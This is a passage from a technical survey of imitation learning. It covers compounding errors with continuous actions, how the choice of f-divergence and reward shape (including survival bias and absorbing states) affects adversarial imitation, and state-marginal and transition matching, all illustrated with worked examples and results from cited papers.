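Robots present another difficulty because their actions are real numbers. If a learner's torque is off by 0.001 at every step, it disagrees with the expert in every episode, so $p = 1$ and Foster and colleagues' argument gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, for deterministic policies, a learner cannot match the expert as closely as this argument requires.

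They also prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. A smooth, deterministic learner that imitates well therefore destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, random or zero control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

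The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. This is further evidence that changing the objective isn't enough and that practice in the environment protects the adversarial methods. The result describes a worst case, though, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

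Offline methods can sometimes avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that BC avoids it if the expert's data are spread widely enough, and that policies with memory or with randomness that varies by state can avoid their lower bound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies exploratory demonstrations and action chunking (committing to several actions at a time) as remedies.

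*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunks of length $k$ reduce the worst-case growth from $2^T$ to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. A policy that chooses each action separately from an earlier state achieves the same reduction, so the benefit in this analysis comes from predicting actions from past states rather than from making fewer decisions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) rounds actions to a finite set so that the log loss applies. The rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense.

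### A simple reward and a complicated policy

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an adversarial method that uses demonstrations to choose among reward functions and learns the dynamics by interacting with the environment. BC uses demonstrations to choose among policies. The adversarial method therefore needs fewer demonstrations than BC when the class of possible rewards is small. BC is preferable when the expert's policy is simple and deterministic but the environment is random and complex.

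The simulated robots probably belong to the first case. Walker2d mainly rewards moving forward and staying upright, with a penalty for excessive force, but the policy has to coordinate six joints at every step to earn that reward. A few trajectories may be enough for a suitably restricted discriminator to distinguish good walking from bad. The learner can then find the right joint movements by practising in the simulator, which requires no further demonstrations.

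## How much does the choice of divergence matter?

A learner that can match the expert perfectly ends up in the same place whichever f-divergence it minimises, because they are all zero at a match. Close to a match they also have the same shape. For any $f$ that is smooth at $u=1$,

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\Vert\, \rho_\pi) \;\approx\; \frac{f''(1)}{2} \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big(u(s,a)-1\big)^2.$$

The factor $f''(1)$ is 1 for both KL divergences and ¼ for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the one-step problem with options A and B, both KLs are 0.020 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.005. When the learner and expert distributions are this close, changing the divergence does little more than rescale the reward. The choice can matter more if the learner cannot match the expert or if its behaviour is still far from the expert's.

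### Left or right of the obstacle

Ke and colleagues consider a racing driver who steers around an obstacle, sometimes left and sometimes right. Suppose the learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles. BC makes the demonstrated angles as likely as possible by centring the curve on their average. That average is straight ahead, so the car hits the obstacle.

The two sides are modes, or peaks, of the expert's distribution. The forward KL is mode-covering, so it becomes infinite if the learner leaves out either side. If the learner drives down the middle, where the expert never goes, the mode-seeking reverse KL becomes infinite.

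Ke and colleagues reduced the problem to a single choice between going left, right or straight on. The expert goes left and right equally often and never goes straight on. The learner can always go left, always go right, or use a mixed policy that goes straight on with probability $q$ and otherwise splits evenly between left and right.

| Divergence from the expert | Always left | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
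| Forward KL | infinite | $-\log(1-q)$ |
| Reverse KL | $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | below 0.216 if $q < \tfrac12$ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | $q$ |

Forward KL is lower for the mixed policy than for a safe one even if the mixed policy crashes 99% of the time. Jensen-Shannon and total variation are lower for the mixed policy if it crashes less than half the time. Only reverse KL is always lower for a safe policy, provided the expert never crashes. If one demonstration in a thousand goes straight on, reverse KL is lower for the mixed policy when it crashes less than about one time in six, because a policy that always takes the same side still has a reverse KL of 0.69. Ke and colleagues likewise found that reverse KL favoured one side except when the mixed policy was close to the expert's.

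They then tried a 3×3 grid with an undesirable centre square, which the expert goes around on either side. They listed every policy in the class and computed its exact divergence from the expert. The best policy under reverse KL went around one side, while the best under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon went through the centre. Policies trained by gradient steps showed the same pattern.

Their tests on simulated robots show less about modes, because the demonstrations came from a trained policy with only one way of moving. Training also kept getting stuck until they mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 0.2. Reverse KL then scored higher than GAIL on three robots and about the same on three others. Because training used the true reward, these scores are weak evidence about imitation from demonstrations alone.

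Mode-seeking helps when a policy cannot represent two options. A policy that could put half its probability on each side would match the driver under any divergence. Settling on one mode is harmless only if the modes are interchangeable. For example, a goalkeeper who learns from an expert to dive left every time has lost the expert's unpredictability.

### Rewards that teach the learner to survive or to give up

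Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best if episodes can end early, for instance when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. Standard implementations give no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step, so whether ending early is good or bad for the learner depends on the constant.

GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so it can favour prolonging the episode over imitating the expert, a problem called survival bias. Suppose an expert reaches a goal in 10 steps, after which the episode ends, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A learner that copies the expert perfectly has $D = \tfrac12$ and collects 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 6.6. If it instead wanders forever in states where the discriminator's probability that it is the expert is only 10%, it collects 0.105 per step, for a discounted total of 10.5.

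Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, gives a threshold on the discount factor for an idealised discriminator that assigns a reward of 1 to an expert action and 0 to anything else. One step from the goal, finishing gives a return of 1. Stepping back and forth forever gives $\gamma + \gamma^3 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is larger whenever $\gamma > 0.618$, as it nearly always is in practice.

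A reward of $\log D$ is always negative and has the opposite effect. A walking robot that matches an expert who never falls gets −0.69 per step, or about −69 in total. If it falls over after 10 steps of movement that the discriminator rates as 1% likely to be the expert's, it gets −44, so the learner does better by falling. The reverse KL reward, $\log u$, can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative.

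Wang compared eight reward shapes using GAIL with five expert trajectories. The table shows five of these shapes, with returns scaled so that the expert scores about 1. HalfCheetah is the only one of the four robots whose episodes never end early.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log u$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| $\log D$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
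| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| $D$ | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| $e^D$ | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The choice of reward makes no visible difference on HalfCheetah, but on the other tasks it determines whether the learner succeeds at all. Those tasks reward staying upright, so survival bias helps, and GAIL's reward scores highly partly because it discourages falling. But the bias can be too strong. The reward $e^D$ gives at least 1 per step for any behaviour and only 1.65 for a perfect match, so the learner gains little by imitating once it can stay alive.

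Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a fix in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). When an episode ends, the agent moves to an absorbing state and stays there forever. They extend the expert's recordings in the same way, and the discriminator learns a reward for the absorbing state as it does for any other. In the walking example, a learner that falls after 10 steps spends 90% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, while the expert spends almost none there. The discriminator therefore penalises the learner for being there, so falling no longer ends the punishment. In the goal example, the expert spends 90% of its time in the absorbing state, so finishing earns a high reward.

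The absorbing state also makes every run endless, so adding a constant to the reward again has no effect on which policy is best, as in the theory. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also switched to reinforcement learning that reuses old experience, so its overall gain in efficiency does not measure the effect of the absorbing state alone.

### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran an experiment large enough to separate these effects. They built one configurable program with more than 50 design choices, including four reward functions, four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularising the discriminator, and trained more than 500,000 agents. The ten tasks covered five simulated walking and running robots and a five-fingered hand that opens doors, hammers nails and turns a pen. The demonstrations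 came from trained policies for eight tasks and from people for the other two. Each dataset had 11 trajectories, with only every twentieth step kept.

They drew each agent's settings at random and scored it by its average return over all of training, which favours fast learners. They compared rewards by the 95th percentile of the scores of agents that used each one. This is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best.

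Five of the tasks have episodes that end early when the agent does badly. On these tasks, $-\log(1-D)$ performed much better than the other rewards, but adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent imitation was survival bias.

With the absorbing state, the reverse KL reward $\log u$ was best on every task with demonstrations from trained policies, and $\log D$ was only slightly worse. GAIL's reward did worse on the pen task and on Humanoid, the most complex of the walking robots, but it was best on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

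Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, so their recordings varied in length, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps and inevitably spent time in states that no demonstration covered. Under reverse KL, the reward for such states has no lower limit, and avoiding them can dominate training, whereas GAIL's reward never falls below zero. The explanation fits, but it rests on two tasks, and the human data differed in other ways too. For example, people pause to think, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed.

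FAIRL's reward did so much worse than the others in the first round that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. They blame its exponential term, and limiting the size of the rewards helped considerably. But a limit would not fully solve the problem, because the reward's slope would still have the wrong sign where the policy nearly matches the expert.

Rescaling the observations before feeding them to the networks often had a much larger effect than changing the reward or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task.

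### One divergence, several scores

*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tried to avoid choosing a divergence by learning one. It adds a third neural network for the conjugate $f^*$, built so that its output is always a convex function of its input. After each update, the method shifts this function so that the minimum of $f^*(t)-t$ is zero, which guarantees $f(1)=0$. The discriminator and the $f^*$ network are trained together to maximise the measured divergence, while the policy is trained to minimise it.

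The idea is that the largest divergence gives the learner the most room to improve. But the two constraints do not fix the scale of $f$, and doubling $f$ doubles the divergence, so the largest divergence in the family is infinite unless the learner already matches the expert. In practice, the size of the network and the number of training steps must limit the search.

The table shows some of the average returns for trajectories of about 50 steps. RKL-VIM is the reverse KL method of Ke and colleagues, and the AIRL implementation also targets the reverse KL.

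| Task (expert's return) | Trajectories | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4,501) | 4 | 4,047 | 2,276 | 3,194 | 4,481 |
| HalfCheetah (4,501) | 25 | 4,340 | 4,501 | 2,952 | 4,445 |
| Hopper (3,593) | 4 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 |
| Walker2d (5,657) | 4 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 |
| Walker2d (5,657) | 25 | 3,816 | 4,599 | 4,507 | 5,148 |

f-GAIL usually wins, though not always, as Zhang and colleagues say it does. AIRL beats it on HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories, and BC beats it on Hopper with four (3,129). The two reverse KL columns are more revealing. On Walker2d with four trajectories they are 2,250 points apart, further than either is from GAIL. If two implementations of one divergence can differ by that much, a gap between methods with different divergences is not good evidence about the divergences.

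Some of these differences come from numerical problems. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) ran the original algorithm of Ke and colleagues on four simulated robots. With KL divergence in either direction, every run failed because the policy's gradients exploded. The discriminator's output is unbounded, and in these versions the policy's reward is that output or its exponential, up to sign and a constant.

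To fix this, they define the reward first, by passing the discriminator's output through a sigmoid that keeps it between 0 and 1, and then apply the inverse of $f^*$ to obtain the $T$ used in the expert's side of the bound. Any awkward scaling now affects only the discriminator, where it does less harm because the discriminator learns by ordinary backpropagation. With 20 demonstrations and ten random seeds per method, forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and GAIL's divergence all produced policies close to the expert's.

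The success of forward KL contradicts the claim by Ghasemipour and colleagues that it leaves no training signal. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that forward KL worked because their discriminator was not optimal. However, the reward $u$ has the right gradient even when the discriminator is optimal.

The repair also changes the objectives. For forward KL, the ideal reward $u$ becomes $\min(u,1)$. For reverse KL, the ideal reward in this formulation is $\log u - 1$, so a perfect discriminator confined to the range from 0 to 1 would give zero reward until $u$ exceeded about 2.7, leaving no signal near a match. The method labelled reverse KL still worked, presumably because its discriminator was far from perfect. The divergences differed more when the demonstrations contained only states, but none was best on every robot.

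### A reward function found by a language model

Chirra and colleagues searched for a good reward function directly rather than choosing a divergence. They started from four known rewards: GAIL's, AIRL's, FAIRL's and $\log D$. In each of ten generations, they drew 20 pairs of functions from the current population and gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, the code and score of both functions in each pair. The model analysed why one might have done better and wrote a new function. The researchers trained policies with each new function and kept the best ten functions for the next generation.

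The score was the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's behaviour and the demonstrations, so the search did not use the true reward. It ran on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders and tested 200 functions in three hours. The winner, in terms of the discriminator's logit $\ell = \log u$, was

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell) + 1\big] = \sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell),$$

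where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The reward rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is ¼ at a match.

On Space Invaders, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting functions. Chirra and colleagues then tested it unchanged on two other games and five simulated robots. The next table compares it with three textbook divergences. Scores are averages over 16 random seeds, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

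| Task | Discovered reward | Squared Hellinger | Pearson χ² | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Breakout | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The gaps are largest on the two games, Asterix and Breakout, where all three textbook divergences score zero. This looks like survival bias again, because their rewards, $\sqrt u - 1$, $2(1 - 1/u)$ and $\pm\tfrac12$, are all negative whenever the learner visits a pair more often than the expert, and episodes in the games could end early. Adding a constant to these rewards would leave the divergences unchanged and might improve the scores. On the robots, whose episodes had a fixed length, squared Hellinger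 comes close to the discovered reward or beats it.

Chirra and colleagues say the discovered reward succeeds because it is bounded and nearly zero for poor behaviour. At a logit of −2, which they associate with random play, it is 0.002, less than 1% of its value when the learner matches the expert. GAIL's reward at the same logit is 0.127, or 18% of its value at a match. The discovered reward therefore gives a learner an incentive to stay in the game but very little reward for surviving while playing badly.

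The discovered reward's advantage over GAIL also depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Averaged over the three games, the discovered reward scored 0.85 to GAIL's 0.73 with a gradient penalty, and 0.80 to 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. GAIL scored higher with no regularisation (0.85 to 0.80) and with an entropy bonus (0.73 to 0.61). On Asterix alone, the discovered reward's score ranged from 0.12 to 1.33 depending on the regulariser.

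According to Chirra and colleagues, the discovered reward does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and therefore has no theoretical guarantee. The gradient test gives a different answer. A reward $g(u)$ has the right gradient for an f-divergence if $g'(u) = u f''(u)$. Given any increasing $g$, one can solve this for $f''$, which is then positive, and integrate twice to get a convex $f$. The discovered reward is increasing, and the corresponding function is

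$$f(u) = \frac u2\left[\arctan u + \log\frac{\sqrt{1+u^2}}{1+u}\right] - c, \qquad c = \frac{\pi}{8} - \frac{\log 2}{4}.$$

This divergence would be an unlikely choice on theoretical grounds, but it is zero only when the learner's distribution matches the expert's. Training on the discovered reward also reduces it, under the usual assumptions of an optimal discriminator and small policy steps, so the reward is as well founded as GAIL's. The same argument applies to any reward that always rises with the density ratio. Belonging to the family is therefore only a weak reason to choose a reward, and a designer cannot use it to predict which reward will train well.

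### When the expert and learner do not overlap

All f-divergences compare the two distributions point by point, without accounting for the distance between points. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a problem early in training, when the learner often visits states that the expert never visited.

Suppose the expert always stands at one spot and the learner stands 10 metres away. Both KL divergences are infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, its maximum. Moving the learner to 5 metres away changes none of these values. A perfect discriminator still classifies every sample correctly, and GAIL's reward is zero at both distances, so the reward doesn't favour the closer position.

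Estimation is also difficult when the distributions overlap only slightly. The best $T$ for the reverse KL is $-1/u$, which is unbounded as $u$ approaches zero, and Ke and colleagues warn that estimating it may take exponentially many samples. One remedy they mention is adding random noise to both sets of samples so that they overlap. If the noise in the example is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the KL is 50 at a distance of 10 metres and 12.5 at 5 metres, so moving closer now reduces it.

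The Wasserstein distance takes the geometry into account from the start. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. In the example it is simply 10 metres, then 5. It can also be written as a contest much like the one in f-MAX:

$$W_1(\rho_E, \rho_\pi) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[g(s,a)],$$

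where $g$ may change by at most one unit per unit of distance (a 1-Lipschitz function). The policy uses $g$ as its reward. Because $g$ cannot drop suddenly, it has to slope down gradually between the expert and the learner, and the learner can follow the slope.

The drawback is that someone has to define distance. Zhu and colleagues stress that this choice determines which behaviours count as similar. Under straight-line distance, a robot on the wrong side of a wall would count as close to its goal, even though it might need to go around the whole building to get there. A robot's state also includes both joint angles and speeds, so the result depends on how differences in radians are weighted against differences in radians per second.

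In practice the contrast with f-divergences is smaller, because most adversarial methods already restrict the discriminator. A gradient penalty, for example, can give the reward a useful slope even where the samples do not overlap. Chirra and colleagues included a Wasserstein version of GAIL in their comparison and used a gradient penalty for every method. The Wasserstein version scored 0.52 on Asterix and 0.91 on Breakout, against 0.52 and 0.85 for ordinary GAIL. On the robot tasks, it was within 0.02 of squared Hellinger on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but scored lower on Walker2d (0.89 against 0.98) and much lower on Reacher (0.42 against 0.94).

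## What changes when only the visited states are matched?

A divergence can compare two distributions over states as easily as two over state-action pairs. Leaving out the actions allows imitation from video, which shows where a demonstrator went but not the forces that moved the joints. A designer can also do without a demonstrator and specify how much time the learner should spend in each state.

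In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) started from a designed target distribution over states. They wanted a robot to learn a single policy for exploring its surroundings before anyone tells it what to look for, and they called this problem state marginal matching (SMM).

### A target density and an entropy bonus

The designer supplies a target density $p^*(s)$, and the learner minimises the reverse KL from its own state marginal to that target. Writing out the logarithm splits the objective in two:

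$$\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s) \,\Vert\, p^*(s)\big) \;=\; -\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log p^*(s)] + H[\rho_\pi(s)]\Big).$$

The state entropy $H[\rho_\pi(s)] = -\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\log\rho_\pi(s)$ is high when the learner spreads its time over many states. Without this term, the learner would go to the most likely state under the target and stay there. If the target is uniform, the first term is constant, so the learner only has to maximise the entropy.

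State entropy differs from the action entropy in GAIL's objective. A learner that picks every step at random has the highest possible action entropy, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 steps from where it started.

Together the two terms give a reward of $\log p^*(s) - \log \rho_\pi(s)$, which is the reverse KL reward $\log u$ with states in place of state-action pairs. The designer controls $\log p^*$, which acts as an ordinary reward function. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues took existing task rewards and set $p^*(s) \propto \exp r(s)$. Choosing a target density is therefore much like choosing a reward, and SMM adds the incentive to spread out across states.

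That incentive is not always necessary. Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) found in *BRAXLINES*, a toolkit for designing simulated behaviour, that $\log p^*$ alone sometimes did about as well as full matching on targets with several peaks. Even without the incentive, a policy that acts randomly spreads out to some extent.

The best target for a search is not always the distribution of the things being sought. Suppose an object is in room A nine times out of ten and otherwise in room B, and the learner can check one room per episode but remembers nothing between episodes. If it checks A with probability $x$, it needs $0.9/x + 0.1/(1-x)$ episodes on average. Copying the 90/10 split takes 2 episodes, and so does an even split. The best choice is 75/25, which takes 1.6. Lee and colleagues derive the general rule, a target proportional to the square root of the goal probabilities. (A searcher with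 a memory would check A and then B, and need only 1.1 episodes.)

### Why the learner averages over its past policies

The reward depends on the learner's state marginal, so it changes whenever the policy does. Lee and colleagues fit a density model $q(s)$ to the states the learner visits, and train the policy on $\log p^*(s) - \log q(s)$. They describe this as a game in which the policy is rewarded for reaching states to which the model assigns low probability, while the model learns to predict which states the policy visits.

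Simply taking turns can produce a cycle. At the earlier fork, where the target is an even split, each fully trained policy always takes the road the previous policy did not take. No single policy explores both roads, and more training does not help.

Fictitious play, a method from game theory, breaks the cycle by having each player respond to the average of everything the other has done. At the fork, the model now fits the average of all past policies. The policies still switch between always right and always left, but the average share of left turns goes from 60% to 30%, 53%, 40% and 52%, approaching 50%. The final product is this average, which the learner carries out by picking one of its past policies at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end.

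Averaging also keeps the steps small. The tenth policy moves the average only a tenth of the way towards itself, however much it differs from the ninth. The adversarial methods in earlier sections avoid the same oscillation by changing the policy slowly.

Lee and colleagues say that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in finite time, but the classical theorem they rely on covers games with finitely many strategies and guarantees convergence only in the limit. Their implementation also responds to the latest density model instead of an average of models, which is reasonable because the latest model is fitted to states from all past policies. The procedure then amounts to the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique. Hazan and colleagues had already used this method to maximise state entropy and proved it efficient, as Mutti, De Santi and colleagues note in *Challenging Common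 Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### What SMM achieved

In a small grid world, Lee and colleagues could compute every quantity exactly. One square behaved unpredictably, and exploration methods that reward surprise kept returning to it, while state marginal matching spread its visits evenly. Without averaging, the policy and the model kept switching between the left and right halves of the grid, each in response to the other.

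They also tested a simulated Fetch robot, an arm with a gripper and a block on a table. After a million steps, SMM covered the table at least as evenly as the other methods, though they concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair because SMM maximises evenness. In a more independent test, the goal was at an unknown position. SMM's success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, which rewards prediction error, and SMM reached that method's level in a quarter of the episodes. Without averaging, SMM did about as well as that method.

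SMM policies trained in simulation and run on a real three-fingered robot hand turned a knob further in both directions than policies trained by soft actor-critic, which rewards random actions. The p-values were 0.001 for the furthest anticlockwise turn, 0.019 for the furthest clockwise turn and 0.046 for the number of rotations. The result for the number of rotations is weak evidence because there were only five training runs.

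The match was much less exact when the target was not uniform. When the target had the block on the left half of the table more often than the right, SMM came about twice as close to the target as soft actor-critic, but so did a simple method that counts visits. No method matched the target fully.

### Targets drawn with a short script

Ghasemipour and colleagues studied the same problem at about the same time, but assumed that the designer has samples from the target instead of a formula for its density. Their reward is again a discriminator's logit, which at the optimum equals the same $\log p^* - \log\rho_\pi$, so the two approaches differ only in how they estimate it. Samples are often easier to supply than a formula; for example, a few lines of code can scatter points along a curve. The designer can also choose which features of the state to match, such as position alone.

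Their simplest learner was a point that could move up to one unit per step. Given 4,000 noisy points along a figure of eight, or 16,000 along a spiral, it learned to trace the shape. A simulated arm with seven joints learned to draw a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. With the Fetch robot, they scattered block positions evenly over part of the table and placed the gripper 4 to 6 centimetres from the block. The robot learned to push the block around while keeping it inside this region. They reported these results in pictures and videos, without scores.

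The hardest task was to push a cylinder to a goal. Half of the target points showed the arm moving in a straight line towards the cylinder, and the other half showed the arm and cylinder together at the goal. The paper reports that the trained policy fell far short of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the task's reward.

The target itself may be part of the problem. In their script, half of the target places the cylinder more than 0.17 units from the goal, and the other half nearly always places it within 0.06. A successful push has to cross a ring between them that contains almost no target points, and reverse KL penalises the learner for every step it spends there. Their logits cannot fall below −10, which limits the penalty but may not solve the problem. With that limit, a learner that spends 10 of its 100 steps in the ring and otherwise matches both halves of the target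 has a divergence of 0.90. A learner that approaches the cylinder but never pushes it has a better score, 0.69.

Ghasemipour and colleagues warn in an appendix that a policy may have difficulty finding separate clusters in a hand-made target state distribution. Demonstrations don't leave this gap between clusters, because a demonstrator who pushed the cylinder must have taken it through the ring.

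### Targets that no policy can reach

Both groups present it as an advantage that the target need not be achievable. A demonstrated marginal is always achievable if the learner has the same abilities as the demonstrator, who has already achieved it. A designed target may break the bookkeeping condition from the first section, that the time spent in a state must equal the time spent starting and arriving there. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Learning from Observation*, that the state-action marginals that meet this condition are exactly those that some policy can produce. A state marginal is achievable if each state's time can be divided among actions so that the condition holds.

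The car slips into the ditch with probability 0.01 per step, so even a driver who always steers straight back spends 0.99% of the time there. No driver can match a target that spends no time in the ditch, and the reverse KL to that target is infinite for every driver.

When the target is unreachable, the learner can only get as close as possible, and the closest behaviour may not be what the designer intended. Lee and colleagues tested SMM in a maze of hallways leading out from a central start, with all the target probability at the far ends. Suppose a similar maze has two hallways, each 10 steps long, and episodes last 100 steps. The target puts 49.5% of the time at each end and 1% in the hallways, which keeps the reverse KL finite. Treating the hallways as a single state gives the following results.

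| Behaviour | Time in hallways | Time at the two ends | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end per episode, chosen by coin toss | 10% | 45% and 45% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Both ends in every episode | 30% | 35% and 35% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| The same end in every episode | 10% | 90% and 0% | 0.77 | infinite |

A learner that explores both hallways in every episode scores slightly worse under reverse KL than one that never enters the second hallway, because walking between the ends takes time that the target does not allow for. A learner that explores one hallway per episode matches the target most closely.

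The actual experiment was easier because its target distribution was nearly uniform. The reward was $1/m$ at the ends of $m$ hallways and zero elsewhere. With three hallways, treating this reward as a log density makes the ends only 1.4 times as likely as any other position. SMM fully explored about 60% of the hallways during training, while soft actor-critic rarely exceeded 20%.

### Two drivers with the same state marginal

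Even an exact match of visited states doesn't determine how the driver behaves. If the driver can also affect how often the car leaves the road, one who is a tenth as likely as the expert to leave it at any moment, but takes ten times as long to steer back, will spend the same share of time off the road in the long run.

| | Expert | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving the road | 0.01 | 0.001 |
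| Probability of steering back | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Share of time in the ditch | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Visits to the ditch per 1,000 steps | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Average length of a visit | 1.1 steps | 11.1 steps |

The state marginals are identical, so every divergence between them is zero and SMM would treat the careful driver as a perfect copy.

The difference matters only for some rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, equal state marginals guarantee equal returns. With $+1$ on the road and $-1$ in the ditch, the two drivers earn the same reward on average. Their average rewards differ if there is also a penalty for damaging the car by leaving the road, because that penalty depends on a change of state.

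### What transitions add, and what they still miss

Comparing pairs of successive states distinguishes these drivers. The expert moves from road to ditch in 0.99% of steps and the careful driver in 0.099%. The forward KL divergence between their transition marginals is 0.034, and the reverse is 0.026.

Matching transitions still leaves a gap between imitation from states and imitation from states and actions, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, calculated exactly. Consider the joint distribution of a state, an action and the next state. It factors in two ways:

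$$\rho_\pi(s,a,s') = \rho_\pi(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) = \rho_\pi(s,s')\,\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s').$$

If the expert and the learner act in the same environment, $P$ cancels from their ratio in the first factorisation. The KL between the joint distributions therefore equals the KL between the state-action marginals. The second factorisation splits the same quantity by the chain rule. Splitting the transition part once more gives

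$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\Vert\rho_E(s,a)\big) = {}& \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\Vert\rho_E(s)\big) \\ &+ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s' \mid s)\Vert\rho_E(s' \mid s)\big)\big] \\ &+ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\Vert\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big)\big].\end{aligned}$$

SMM controls only the first line, and transition matching controls the first two. Yang and colleagues call the last line the inverse dynamics disagreement. An inverse dynamics model infers which action caused a given transition, and the disagreement measures how much the two policies differ in the actions they use to produce the same transition.

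Suppose the car can get out of the ditch in first gear or in reverse. The expert uses first gear 90% of the time, while a learner with the same transitions uses it 10% of the time. The disagreement is $0.0099 \times 1.758 \approx 0.017$ nats, and it could not be detected from any recording of the car's position. If only one action can cause each transition, the disagreement is zero and matching transitions is as good as matching actions.

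Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a grid world where several actions, such as walking and jumping, could lead to the same square. When only one action produced each move, GAIL did no better than GAIfO, a version of GAIL that compares state transitions. As they added alternative actions, GAIL increasingly outperformed GAIfO.

A learner that cannot see the expert's actions cannot reduce the disagreement directly. Their method adds a bonus for state-action entropy, which encourages the learner to vary its actions. Using each gear half the time, for example, would cut the disagreement from 0.017 to 0.005. This helps only if the expert's own choices vary. If the expert always used first gear, any use of reverse would make the divergence infinite.

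The next table gives their average returns on three simulated robots.

| What the learner matches | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,896 | −5,062 | 1,022 |
| Transitions | 3,955 | −1,415 | 1,021 |
| Transitions, with the entropy bonus | 5,699 | 2,800 | 3,301 |
| States and actions (GAIL) | 6,279 | 5,509 | 3,250 |
| Expert | 5,989 | 5,747 | 3,646 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, each extra piece of information helps, in the order the decomposition suggests. The effect of the entropy bonus is harder to interpret because the bonus also makes the learner explore more, which could raise the score without bringing its actions closer to the expert's.

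### Learning from observation in 2025 and 2026

According to Burnwal and colleagues, methods usually match transitions when the demonstrator and the learner have the same dynamics. When the dynamics differ, methods tend to match state marginals instead, because the learner may be unable to reproduce the demonstrated sequence. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) still matches transitions, but uses the robot's own experience to give less weight to those the robot cannot perform. This weighting addresses unreachable targets as well as differences between the demonstrator's body and the robot's.

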